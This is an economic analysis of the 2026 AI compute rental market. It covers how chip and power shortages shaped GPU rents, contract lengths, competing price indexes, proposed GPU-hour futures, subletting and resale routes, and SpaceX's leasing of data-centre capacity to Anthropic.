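|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Second company | 40,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 140,000 | 140,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |

Before they trade, more power would help the first company and more chips would help the second. If the first company sells its 40,000 spare chips, or pays the second to house them, total compute rises by 40 percent without a new chip or power line. Had the second company been able to power only 60,000 chips, trade would have brought the total to 120,000, and both companies would then have been short of power. Perfect trade turns many local limits into one limit for everyone:

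total compute with trade = min(all chips, all the chips that available power can run)

Much of the neocloud business consists of such trades. *Neoclouds*, by measuredai, describes the business in layers. Former bitcoin miners own sites with power, neoclouds lease the sites and fill them with chips, and large customers supply the credit by promising to pay the rent. In Microsoft's contract with IREN, for example, Microsoft had plenty of money but too few powered buildings, and IREN had the site.

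But trade takes time, and spare electricity and cooling are hard to move. A developer can ship a rack across an ocean in days, but spare electricity in Texas is no use to a data centre in Virginia. A site designed for older servers may lack the cooling for new ones, and the Ohio campus can't switch to Google's TPUs even if those are the only chips available. Contracts also reserve power for chips that have not arrived, as at CoreWeave. The world can therefore have enough electricity for every chip while thousands of chips sit in boxes. For 2026, the evidence still suggests that chips are the tighter limit overall, because Nvidia delivered more than it had forecast and its customers appear to have put most of those chips into use. This is less clear for 2027, when delays of a few months at several large sites could leave chips without power even if developers had planned enough data centres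 for all of them.

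## How the rental market prices and assigns remaining capacity

A company that cannot buy chips, or lacks the power to run them, can rent them from a company that has both. How much it pays, and whether it gets any chips, dep

ends mostly on how long it will commit to renting.

### Three lengths of commitment

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three segments.

| Commitment | Main customers | Pricing | Who gets chips in a shortage |
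|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months, including on-demand and spot | Anyone with a short or unpredictable need | Posted price for on-demand; spot prices move more often | Mostly customers who already hold them |
| Three months to about three years | AI start-ups and smaller labs | Private negotiation | Customers who accept long terms and pay upfront |
| Four to five years (offtake contracts) | Large AI labs, sometimes through a hyperscaler | Private negotiation over a whole cluster | Customers who signed before the cluster opened |

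Short-term customers mostly get the chips left over from longer contracts, although a few providers, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in renting by the hour. The provider posts a price, and anyone with an account can rent at that price until the chips run out. After that, a new customer can't get one by offering more. In early 2026, customers with on-demand chips refused to give them up even after prices rose, because they doubted they could get them back. Spot customers can still bid for chips, but the provider may take the chips back at any time. SemiAnalysis describes customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on those terms.

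Contracts of three months to three years are negotiable, and a shortage gives providers more bargaining power. Until late 2025, neoclouds competed on price to keep their chips in use. A few months later, they could choose their customers, ask for more money upfront and pick start dates that suited them. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). A well-funded start-up that can't predict its needs in 2028 may therefore lose out to a company with more predictable needs that can sign for three years. Small orders were also hard to fill. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none.

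Four- and five-year contracts cover clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, and labs usually sign them long before the chips arrive. The lab gets a large block of compute and a say in the cluster's design, and the neocloud gets a contract it can borrow against. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Large labs also rent for shorter periods when their big clusters are late or too small, and they renew their old H100 and H200 contracts, which keeps those chips from returning to the market.

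Because long contracts take most of the capacity, a small change in the labs' needs can have a large effect on everyone else. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, with 90,000 under long contracts and 7,000 of the other 10,000 rented by the hour. If a lab takes another 3,000, total demand rises by only about 3 percent, but a customer looking for a few chips by the hour finds none.

### Why on-demand prices stay flat and then jump

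A provider of on-demand chips normally keeps its price fixed and lets the number of rented chips vary. If it offers 10,000 chips at $3 an hour and rentals rise from 6,000 to 9,500, its income grows by 58 percent without a price change. Once nearly all the chips are rented, the provider may decide that most customers would stay at $4 and raise the price. Demand may have been rising for months by then.

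On-demand H100s sold out in the winter of 2025–26 without any earlier change in their price range. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.20 to $3.00 for every month from October to January, and no price for February because none were left to rent.

The share of chips in use gives earlier warning. The data company Ornn calculates occupancy by dividing rented capacity by the capacity that on-demand providers list. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) reports that occupancy of the A100, a chip older than the H100, rose from 74 to 90 percent between March and September 2026. Listed capacity grew 13 percent over the same period, so rented capacity grew about 37 percent (1.13 × 90 ÷ 74), while the price rose only 20 percent.

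Occupancy has limits as a measure of shortage too. It can't go above 100 percent, so once every chip is rented, it can't show the shortage getting worse. It also counts a chip as occupied even if the customer has left it idle.

SemiAnalysis considers the price of one-year contracts the most sensitive measure of a shortage. Providers and customers negotiate it anew for each deal, so it can move when a posted price would not. These customers also feel a shortage first. Companies other than AI labs have no five-year contracts to fall back on, and large buyers turn to one-year contracts when their own clusters fill up. Five-year prices respond less to current conditions because they also depend on what people expect rents to be in 2030.

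### From falling rents to rising ones

H100 rents fell for more than two years. The midpoint of the one-year range dropped from about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Most observers expected rents to keep falling, because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips did the same work more cheaply. The cuts came mainly from smaller providers. According to TrendForce, the largest cloud companies kept their rates mostly unchanged through 2025, so the price gap between the two groups widened.

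By March 2026, the midpoint of the one-year rental price range for the H100 had risen to $2.35, up 38 percent in five months. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on rented chips. It also cites higher server prices, which led some operators to delay new clusters. Carmen Li, who runs the data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand prices at neoclouds had risen 15 to 20 percent since January for the A100, H100 and B200. Simultaneous increases across three generations of chip suggest a general shortage of compute rather than a rush for the newest chip.

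Ornn's price for a B200 then rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz, and the premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80. He notes that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 prices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that releases raise prices, because Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* puts the average gap between new models at 41 days, so almost any price jump would fall within a few weeks of a release. Tunguz's other explanation, that newer models need the additional memory of Blackwell chips, is more convincing because it would also account for the growing premium.

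The table gives later readings alongside the earlier ones.

| Date | Chip | Dollars per GPU-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | 1.70 | One-year contract, midpoint |
| March 2026 | H100 | 2.35 | One-year contract, midpoint |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | 2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals |
| 21 November 2026 | H100 | 3.10 | Silicon Data index |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | 2.31 | Ornn spot index |
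| Late April 2026 | B200 | 4.95 | Ornn spot index |
| August 2026 | B200 | 6.22 | Median on-demand price |
| 21 November 2026 | B200 | 6.94 | Silicon Data index |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | 6.62–8.92 | Range across indexes |

Part of the difference between rows comes from the change of index, so the table can't be used to calculate a monthly growth rate, but the overall rise is too large for that change to explain. There were signs of weakness by the end of November. B300 rents fell 5.7 percent in a week, although B200 rents rose 4.7 percent in the same week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SpaceX had reportedly cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers described start-ups quietly trying to rent out servers.

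### Why the indexes disagree

In early December, the highest published rental price for a B200 was 35 percent above the lowest. Wheat prices from two reputable sources don't differ that much on the same day, but an hour of GPU time is much less standardised than a tonne of wheat.

In mid-October, completed H100 rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29 percent more (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). Negotiated discounts don't explain the whole gap, because the two figures cover different periods and weight providers differently. The advertised median counts each of 36 listings from 34 providers equally, whether a provider rents out ten chips or ten thousand, while the index of completed rentals gives more weight to larger volumes.

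Ornn builds its index only from completed transactions. This avoids stale listings, but in a severe shortage there may be few transactions, and those may be unusual. SemiAnalysis similarly criticizes indexes of posted and on-demand prices, since most rentals by value take place under private contracts. To measure those, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The figures of $1.70 and $2.35 are the midpoints of those ranges and assume that the customer pays about 25 percent upfront. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals itself, so it sees real prices but has an interest in an active market.

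Another cause is how much weight each index gives to hyperscalers, whose prices are usually higher. Suppose a B200 costs $6.50 at a typical neocloud and $12 at a typical hyperscaler:

index = neocloud share × $6.50 + hyperscaler share × $12

The index is about $6.61 with a hyperscaler share of 2 percent and $8.92 with a share of 44 percent. Applying different shares to the same data could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one in December.

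SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index, separate from its survey ranges, that gives hyperscalers extra weight. The H100 composite slipped from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the survey midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38 percent. The composite therefore did not reflect the worst shortage since 2023. Hyperscalers that rarely change their prices could account for much of the gap between the two measures. The gap is still surprising, because SemiAnalysis says it favours sources whose prices move and includes its survey data in the H100 composite.

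The composite's safeguards against bad data may also hide real price changes. SemiAnalysis rejects a provider's new price if it jumps implausibly far within an hour. If a source stops reporting, SemiAnalysis carries forward that source's last accepted price for a limited time. These rules are sensible, but on-demand prices normally stay flat and then jump, so a real increase can look like an error.

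Platts, the S&P Global business best known for pricing oil, gas and electricity, introduced daily prices for accelerators on 1 December 2026. The 16 prices cover on-demand and interruptible service for four Nvidia chips, with each combination priced both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, and AI companies usually charge for their models by the token. Publishing interruptible prices separately keeps them from being confused with on-demand prices. The price per token can still cause confusion because it depends on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour, which varies with the model and the software.

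The Platts prices can serve as a standard only if cloud companies and traders, who have plenty of alternatives, adopt them. In a July document introducing its own H100 index, CF Benchmarks (2026) wrote that no single, transparent reference price was widely established. More candidates have appeared since.

### What a longer contract costs

Customers who commit for five years pay far less per hour than those who commit for a few months. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiles what operators earn per megawatt. The last column converts those figures to an hourly rent per chip, assuming 480 chips per megawatt.

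| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| IREN, three years | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.45 |
| Nscale average, five years | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN, five years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

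Contract length can't explain all of this. Nvidia and Microsoft both signed five-year contracts with IREN, yet Nvidia pays nearly twice as much per megawatt. Microsoft signed in November 2025, when rents were close to their lowest, and paid a fifth of the price upfront. A proper comparison would need contracts of different lengths signed in the same month.

Ornn's August 2026 figures allow such a comparison. It estimates what a customer would pay for the same chip over different terms, which makes it possible to work out the rent implied for later years. If a three-year contract costs less per hour than a one-year contract, the second and third years must be cheaper than the first. For the last two years of a five-year contract:

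implied rent = (60 × five-year price − 36 × three-year price) ÷ 24

| Percent of the one-month price | B200 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | 98 | 86 |
| Three-year contract | 69 | 68 |
| Five-year contract | 54 | 60 |
| Implied for years two and three | 55 | 59 |
| Implied for years four and five | 31 | 47 |

If a B200 rented for $7 an hour by the month, the five-year price would be about $3.77 an hour, and the implied rent in the last two years would be about $2.16. These prices imply that rent would barely fall in the first year and then fall steeply. That pattern would fit a shortage that lasts until manufacturers open new capacity in 2027 and 2028, and newer chips taking customers from the B200.

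These implied rents are not pure forecasts, because a neocloud may accept a lower rent in exchange for five years of certainty. Ornn Data also warns that its term prices are analysts' estimates and that nobody has offered to trade at them. Longer terms do not always bring a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Silicon Data had found some long contracts priced above on-demand rates, because companies would pay extra to secure chips for later.

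### A forecast that failed

A forward curve is a set of prices for future dates, based on what people will pay or accept today. In November 2025, Silicon Data's forward curve for accelerators implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. After that year, the company's index was at $7.21, 84 percent higher.

Suppose a neocloud had relied on the curve and agreed in advance to rent out 24,000 B200s from November 2026 for $3.91 an hour each. If customers used them 80 percent of the time, the neocloud would earn about $555 million a year less than it could at $7.21. Its customers would save that amount, provided the neocloud honored the contract.

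The steep fall in rents implied by Ornn's August prices deserves little confidence as a prediction. The market was just as sure of a fall in late 2025, when nearly everyone expected Blackwell chips to push rents down. The forward curve reflected that belief and turned out too low. One failed forecast doesn't prove that forward curves are always too low, and if companies overreact to that mistake, the next one could easily be too high.

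### Futures on GPU-hours

Two exchange companies have proposed futures contracts that would let companies protect themselves against this sort of error. CME's would follow rental prices for the H100 and B200, using Silicon Data's indexes. Its rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) plans to use Ornn's index (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). ICE's contracts may include the H200 and the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

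ICE's contracts would settle in cash, so nobody would deliver any chips. Suppose a neocloud sells futures on a million GPU-hours at $7. If the index is $5 when the contract ends, the neocloud receives $2 million, which makes up for the lower rents its customers pay. If the index is $9, the neocloud pays $2 million out of its higher rents. A start-up that expects to need chips can buy the same contract to protect itself against rising prices. It will then know roughly what its compute will cost, but it still has to find someone with chips to rent, which would have been the harder problem in February 2026.

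Futures protect a company only if the index moves in step with the rent the company pays or receives. An index that is always $2 too high still works because it rises and falls by the right amount, but one that stays flat while contract prices rise by 38 percent gives no protection against that rise. A neocloud with most of its chips on five-year contracts has little need for futures, because those rents are already fixed.

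CME originally planned to start trading on 5 October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but in early December the contracts were still proposals, subject to regulatory review. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates American futures exchanges, and the law requires that their contracts not be "readily susceptible to manipulation". Manipulation is a serious issue for accelerators because a large provider could raise its posted price for a day without renting out any chips. If the index used posted prices, the provider could then profit from futures it had bought beforehand. An index of completed rentals is harder to manipulate, because someone has to pay the false price. Even then, two friendly companies could rent to each other, and in a thin market a few such deals might be enough to distort the index.

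If regulators approve the futures contracts, the contracts may help lenders more than people who want to rent chips. Lenders insist on highly rated tenants partly because, as SemiAnalysis argues, most banks have no good way to price the risk of falling rents. A neocloud that could lock in its rent with futures might get a loan without such a tenant. This would work only if traders offered contracts that settle several years ahead, but trading in new futures markets is usually mostly in contracts for the nearest months.

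### What high rents prove

High rents show a shortage of installed capacity, meaning chips that already have a building, electricity and an owner who has paid for them. High rents don't show whether the chips, the buildings, the electricity or the money was hardest to get.

Rents are so far above costs that something must be holding back supply. At an event in Berlin in October 2026, Huang said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and used a figure of $40 billion for its yearly revenue. At that rate, an owner would recover the cost in 15 months, before paying for electricity and staff. Cape Fear Advisors points out that $40 billion matches the price of contracts lasting three to six months. Spread over five years, the cost of building is $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, or roughly $2.05 to $2.70 per chip-hour. Short-term customers were paying more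 than three times as much.

If anyone could buy chips, power them and borrow the money, new operators would enter the market until that gap closed. The same gap would exist if factories couldn't make enough chips, if chips sat unused for lack of substations, or if lenders had stopped financing neoclouds. One can tell these causes apart by who collects the extra money. Chip makers can raise their prices when chips are scarce, and landlords benefit when powered buildings are scarce. When credit is scarce, companies that already have cash benefit because they can buy what others cannot.

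In 2026, Nvidia announced higher prices (perhaps mostly to cover the cost of memory), landlords raised their rents, and hyperscalers profited from using their credit ratings to guarantee neoclouds' projects. SemiAnalysis warns that hyperscalers can guarantee only so many projects. If they reached that limit, rents could stay high while Nvidia had unsold chips because buyers could not get loans. The case that chips were the main limit in 2026 therefore depends on Nvidia's deliveries and how quickly its customers installed the chips. High rents are consistent with that case, but rents would be much the same if something else were the main limit.

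Rents can also be high when chips are underused. A start-up that fears losing access to servers may keep paying for ones it barely uses, which makes the market even tighter for other customers. Like double ordering, such hoarding could end suddenly, and rents would then drop without any new supply.

Customers will pay much more for a chip today than they will commit to paying in 2030, which gives some idea of how long they expect the shortage to last. The rent Microsoft pays IREN on a five-year contract is within the range of building costs, and even Nvidia's rent is less than half of CoreWeave's short-term price.

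### Rising rents, falling prices for model output

Chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of the tokens the chips produce fell. On 21 November, Silicon Data's figures showed a B200 renting for $6.94 an hour, and its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gave an average price of $0.65 per million tokens, down from $0.79 a week earlier. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He concludes that the prices AI companies can charge are below their costs and that the gap is widening.

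That conclusion is too quick, because rents are prices per hour and model output is priced per token. What a provider earns from a chip depends on both the price and the speed:

revenue per chip-hour = price per million tokens × millions of tokens per hour

If the price per token halves while better software triples a chip's output, its revenue per hour rises by half. At $0.65 per million tokens, a B200 has to produce about 3,000 tokens a second to earn $6.94 an hour, which is quite possible with a small, efficient model. Ornn Data calculates that a B200 running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at full capacity produced a million output tokens for $0.15 of rent in September, or $0.47 under more realistic conditions. Large models produce fewer tokens per second and cost far more to run, so the average price is a poor guide to whether any particular model makes money.

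The token index can also fall when no developer cuts its prices, because Silicon Data weights each model by usage. Suppose one model costs $5 per million tokens and another costs $0.50. If the expensive model has 20 percent of the usage, the average is $1.40. If customers switch to the cheaper model and the expensive one's share drops to 10 percent, the average falls 32 percent, to $0.95.

The switch from closed to open models may itself have raised rents. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own models mostly on capacity they rent on multi-year contracts, whereas anyone who wants to offer an open-weight model can rent chips by the hour or the month. When a customer switches to an open model, some demand moves from the long-term market to the short-term market. Galaxy, an investment firm, reports that open models made up 75 percent of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers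 choose among many models, up from 27 percent in January 2025. It argues that open models have pushed up short- and medium-term rents. OpenRouter's customers tend to shop around for models, so the shift across the whole market was probably smaller. If Galaxy is right, short-term rents exaggerate the growth in total demand for compute, because part of their rise comes from demand moving from the long-term market.

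Galaxy also believes that customers spend what they save on more tokens. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Token use has grown enormously, but rents depend on how much customers spend, and Phillips reports that growth in AI spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, told him that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most. Ramp has data only on its own customers, but the heaviest users should be the most likely to spend their savings on more AI.

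Slower spending is a bigger threat to rents than cheaper tokens. Labs can use investors' money to pay higher rents for a while, and many signed their main contracts when chips were cheaper, so their costs rise slowly. Eventually the money has to come from customers. If it doesn't, labs would probably give up their short-term rentals first, because those cost the most per hour and are the easiest to end. Short-term rents would then fall, while tenants on five-year contracts would keep paying the same rates.

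## Subletting, brokers and the resale of hardware

A lab that rents chips by the month can stop renting when it no longer needs them. A lab with four years left on a contract has to keep paying or find someone else who wants the chips. A company that owns its chips can also sell them. Spare capacity reaches new users in four main ways.

| Route | What the new user gets | Who carries the main risk | What the new user may not get |
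|---|---|---|---|
| Subletting | Time on part of a rented cluster | The original tenant, who still owes the full rent | A contract with the provider, or room to grow |
| Resale by a hyperscaler | A whole cluster for several years | The hyperscaler, if the lab stops paying | Ownership, or an early way out |
| Broker or exchange | Chip time from any holder with a suitable lot | The two parties, unless an exchange guarantees the deal | Thousands of connected chips |
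| Sale of servers | The hardware | The buyer | Electricity, a full warranty, or support |

### Subletting part of a cluster

In early 2026, when chips were hardest to find, SemiAnalysis heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces. Rents had risen, so a tenant with an older contract could charge more than it paid.

By December, however, some start-ups seemed to have committed to more servers than they needed, according to brokers who spoke to The Information. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them is a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business. Even a healthy company can end up paying for idle chips, because it rents its servers between training runs as well as during them.

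An offer to sublet is therefore weak evidence of a glut, and the price is more informative. Suppose a start-up rents 1,000 B200s at $5 an hour each and has no use for them for six weeks. The rent for that period is about $5 million. If it can sublet them at $7, it makes about $2 million, and chips are clearly scarce. If the best offer is $3, it will probably accept, because recovering $3 million is better than nothing. The provider might refuse the same offer, since its other customers would then ask for $3 too. Tenants with surplus chips can thus push prices down faster than providers would.

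Standard cloud terms usually forbid customers from reselling capacity without the provider's permission, though a large customer may negotiate that right. The provider doesn't want its customers to undercut it, and it needs to know who is using its machines, especially now that US export rules cover remote access. A start-up may also prefer to keep quiet about subletting because investors would ask why it had rented so much capacity.

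The subtenant depends on a start-up that isn't in the business of renting out chips. The subtenant may have to ask the start-up for help when a server fails, and could lose access to chips it has already paid for if the start-up stops paying the provider.

### Renting on to a lab

When a hyperscaler rents a cluster from a neocloud and sublets it to a lab, permission is rarely a problem, because the neocloud knows the plan from the start. The lab gets a whole connected cluster, often as "bare metal" (without the provider's software) so that the lab's engineers can tune the machines.

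The hyperscaler takes a large risk in this arrangement, which SemiAnalysis calls a win for everyone. Suppose it rents 24,000 chips for five years at $3 per chip-hour and charges a lab $3.50, earning about $105 million a year. If the lab fails after two years and the going rent has dropped to $2, the hyperscaler will have earned about $210 million and will lose about $630 million over the remaining three years.

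These chains also make demand look bigger than it is. The neocloud reports a contract with the hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler reports one with the lab, so anyone who adds up the two companies' order books counts the same chips twice.

### Brokers and exchanges

A broker charges a fee to match a holder of spare chips with a customer who wants them. It usually doesn't own the chips, so a customer whose cluster doesn't work as promised has to take that up with the holder. An exchange tries to make deals between strangers easier by setting standard lots and contract terms. It may also hold the customer's payment until the chips are working.

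Brokers are useful because the market is hard to search. SemiAnalysis compared finding a cluster in early 2026 to buying drugs, because a customer had to know whom to ask.

Brokers' impressions of the market can mislead, however. If a start-up asks five brokers for 500 chips and each broker calls the same ten providers, every provider hears about the request five times, and the shortage looks worse than it is. When the shortage gives way to a surplus, one spare cluster offered through five brokers looks like five. The reports of December 2026 may contain some of this double counting.

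Brokers and exchanges cannot combine small lots of chips into a large cluster. Four groups of 1,000 chips in four cities can run a trained model about as well as 4,000 chips in one building, but they are a poor choice for training a large one, because training requires all the chips to exchange results constantly.

### Selling the servers

The buyer of a server gets full control of it but has to transport, power and cool it. Some of the manufacturer's warranty may remain, but the buyer has to check whether the warranty, support and software licences pass to a second owner. If the seller borrowed against the chips, it will normally need its lender's consent to sell them.

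High rents give an owner little reason to sell. At $5 an hour and 80 percent use, an H200 brings in about $35,000 a year before electricity and staff costs. An owner with a powered building will want a price that replaces several years of that income. The most likely sellers are companies that have no power for their chips, need cash quickly, can no longer serve their intended customers, or want the space for newer machines.

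In a severe shortage, a used server can be worth more than a new one. If a new chip takes a year to arrive, a buyer who gets a used one immediately gains a year's rent. At August's prices, a year's rent for a B200 was about $44,000, most of the price of a new Blackwell chip with its share of the rack. That premium disappears when the wait does, and the price of used servers can fall sharply even if they work as well as before.

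The size of the used-server market and its usual prices are much less certain than rents. Companies sell privately, and an advertised price may be for a server that nobody buys. Servers with the same chip also differ in memory, networking and condition, so their sale prices may not be comparable.

Much of the stock on offer in late 2026 appears to have been new. Faisal relays reports that some companies were rushing to sell off inventory and that server makers were cutting prices and delivery times, but he doesn't say how many servers were for sale or at what price. Stan reports thousands of B300s for sale. If there were 10,000 at $55,000 each, they would be worth $550 million, less than half a day of Nvidia's data-centre sales. A stock of that size could lower prices for small buyers, but it would barely affect the world's total supply.

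### SpaceX as a landlord

In the largest known transfer of chip time in 2026, SpaceX rented Anthropic a data centre, Colossus 1, that SpaceX could not use well itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because data took too long to travel between them and the chips did not match. Anthropic, meanwhile, had too few chips for its customers. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic made use during busy hours count more heavily against subscribers' limits. The chips were probably worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, because a site that is hard to include in a large training run can still be used to answer customers' requests.

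Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment at the full rate was closer to $3.75 billion. The short notice period protected Anthropic if it needed fewer chips, but it also let SpaceX take them back.

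In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its GPU rental prices. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe, gives the most detailed account. SpaceX reduced the price of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google paid for large ones. This removed the premium of roughly 40 percent that small customers had been paying. SemiAnalysis attributes the cut to SpaceX's many short leases and the new chips it expects in 2027, which give it good reason to rent out its existing chips early.

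SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would give up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. Accounts of this differ, though they rest on the same client note. Cailianshe wrote that Anthropic would not renew the lease, while 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) says only that it might not. Parekh wrote that Anthropic had already returned the chips. SpaceX was offering them from early 2027, so Anthropic was probably still using them in November.

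The H200 cluster was a small part of what Anthropic rented. SpaceX was asking new tenants for $5 an hour per chip, which comes to about $180 million a month for 50,000 chips. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, two and a half times the amount agreed in May. At the $5 price, giving up the H200s would cut Anthropic's spending with SpaceX by only about 6 percent. This pattern is consistent with a company replacing old chips with new ones.

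Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk first replied that he would be happy to have the capacity back, then said that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. Neither side's statements settle whether Anthropic will keep renting, because Musk wants to attract tenants and Anthropic may want a lower price. 凤凰网 reports no reason from Anthropic for giving up the H200s.

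SpaceX's price for the H200s was about 23 percent below the chip's going rent of $6.53, according to Ornn. Cailianshe's report treats this discount as a sign that SpaceX expects rents to fall. It may be, but chip owners also give discounts for large lots and long leases, and SpaceX had 50,000 chips to rent out at once.

Musk gave a different account, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He said that rents were falling for lots of up to about 5,000 chips but rising for tightly connected clusters, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up. These claims could all be true. If a tenth of SpaceX's chips were in small lots and their rent fell from $15.25 to $11, the average would still rise as long as the rent for the rest went up from $11 by more than about 4.3 percent. Musk has an interest in saying that his main product is getting more expensive,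 so his admission that rents for small lots are falling is more credible than his claims about rising rents.

SpaceX may rent out more computing power in the future. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026) argues that Musk is buying far more than he needs and has to find large customers to rent the surplus. It cites estimates by the bank Nomura that SpaceX became Nvidia's biggest customer in the second half of 2026 and will take 20 to 40 percent of Nvidia's 72-chip racks in 2027. If that happens and SpaceX keeps renting out much of its capacity, who Musk rents to will matter more to other labs than who Nvidia sells to.

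SpaceX's own target is even higher, at about 10 gigawatts of new computing capacity in 2027, according to 凤凰网. That is two-thirds of the power needed to run everything Nvidia would sell in a year at the October quarter's rate. Nvidia expects to sell more in 2027, but SpaceX would still need an improbably large share of Nvidia's output.

### How well these routes allocate chips

Rental and resale give the holder of an idle chip a reason to let someone else use it. This incentive seems to have changed how SpaceX treats its own staff. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk warned engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs, and that he has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. When a chip sits idle, SpaceX now loses the rent Anthropic or Google would have paid for it, whereas it lost little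 before it had tenants.

Transaction costs discourage small sublets. Suppose lawyers and engineers cost $50,000 for each sublet, whatever its size. A month's use of 64 chips at $5 an hour per chip costs about $234,000, so the fixed cost adds 21 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent for 5,000 chips. Many small lots will therefore stay idle even if someone would pay for them, unless an exchange makes the paperwork much cheaper.

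Opaque prices cause another loss. A start-up that last saw B200s at $9 may turn down $6 for its surplus because it doesn't know that $6 is now the best it can get. The chips go unused while it waits for a better offer.

Resold and sublet chips go to the highest bidder, who doesn't always have the best use for them. A lab spending investors' money can outbid a hospital or a university. Resale also does little for a newcomer that wants to train a large model, because only a few providers could rent it a large enough cluster of connected chips.

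### Hoarding or use?

The customers who refused to release on-demand chips in early 2026 may have been hoarding chips they didn't need, or they may have been using them. A tenant with an idle chip has reason to keep it if:

chance of failing to get it back × loss from being without it > rent saved by giving it up

Suppose a B200 rents for $3,650 a month, and a start-up would lose $10,000 if it gave up the chip and couldn't find another when it needed one. If the start-up sees a 50 percent chance of that, its expected loss is $5,000, which is more than the rent, so it keeps the chip. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $1,000, so it gives up the chip. Lower rent by itself makes hoarding cheaper, so falling rents reduce hoarding mainly by making tenants confident that chips will be available later.

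If rents fall, hoarders should release their chips quickly, whereas tenants who need theirs should keep them and may even rent more at the lower price. But real users will also give up chips if their own customers leave, so there are three cases to separate.

| Why rents fall | Chips offered by existing tenants | Work done by all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarders lose their fear of a shortage | Rise quickly | Stays the same, or rises as idle chips find users |
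| New chips arrive while use keeps growing | Change little | Rises |
| Customers use less AI | Rise | Falls |

Occupancy figures include chips that are rented but idle, so electricity use or the number of tokens produced would be a better guide to which case applies.

Several reports suggest companies were holding idle chips. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes allegations that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month while some sites had no electricity to run them. If so, Nvidia does not always hold back chips until a customer's site is ready. Amazon may have accepted the racks to keep its place in the queue, or its buildings may have been late. In the opinion piece *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, Sherman (2026) blames start-ups' difficulty finding compute on idle chips in ordinary companies. The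 95 percent in the title is hard to reconcile with Oracle's report that 97.5 percent of its GPUs were in use, though the two figures cover different owners and may define use differently.

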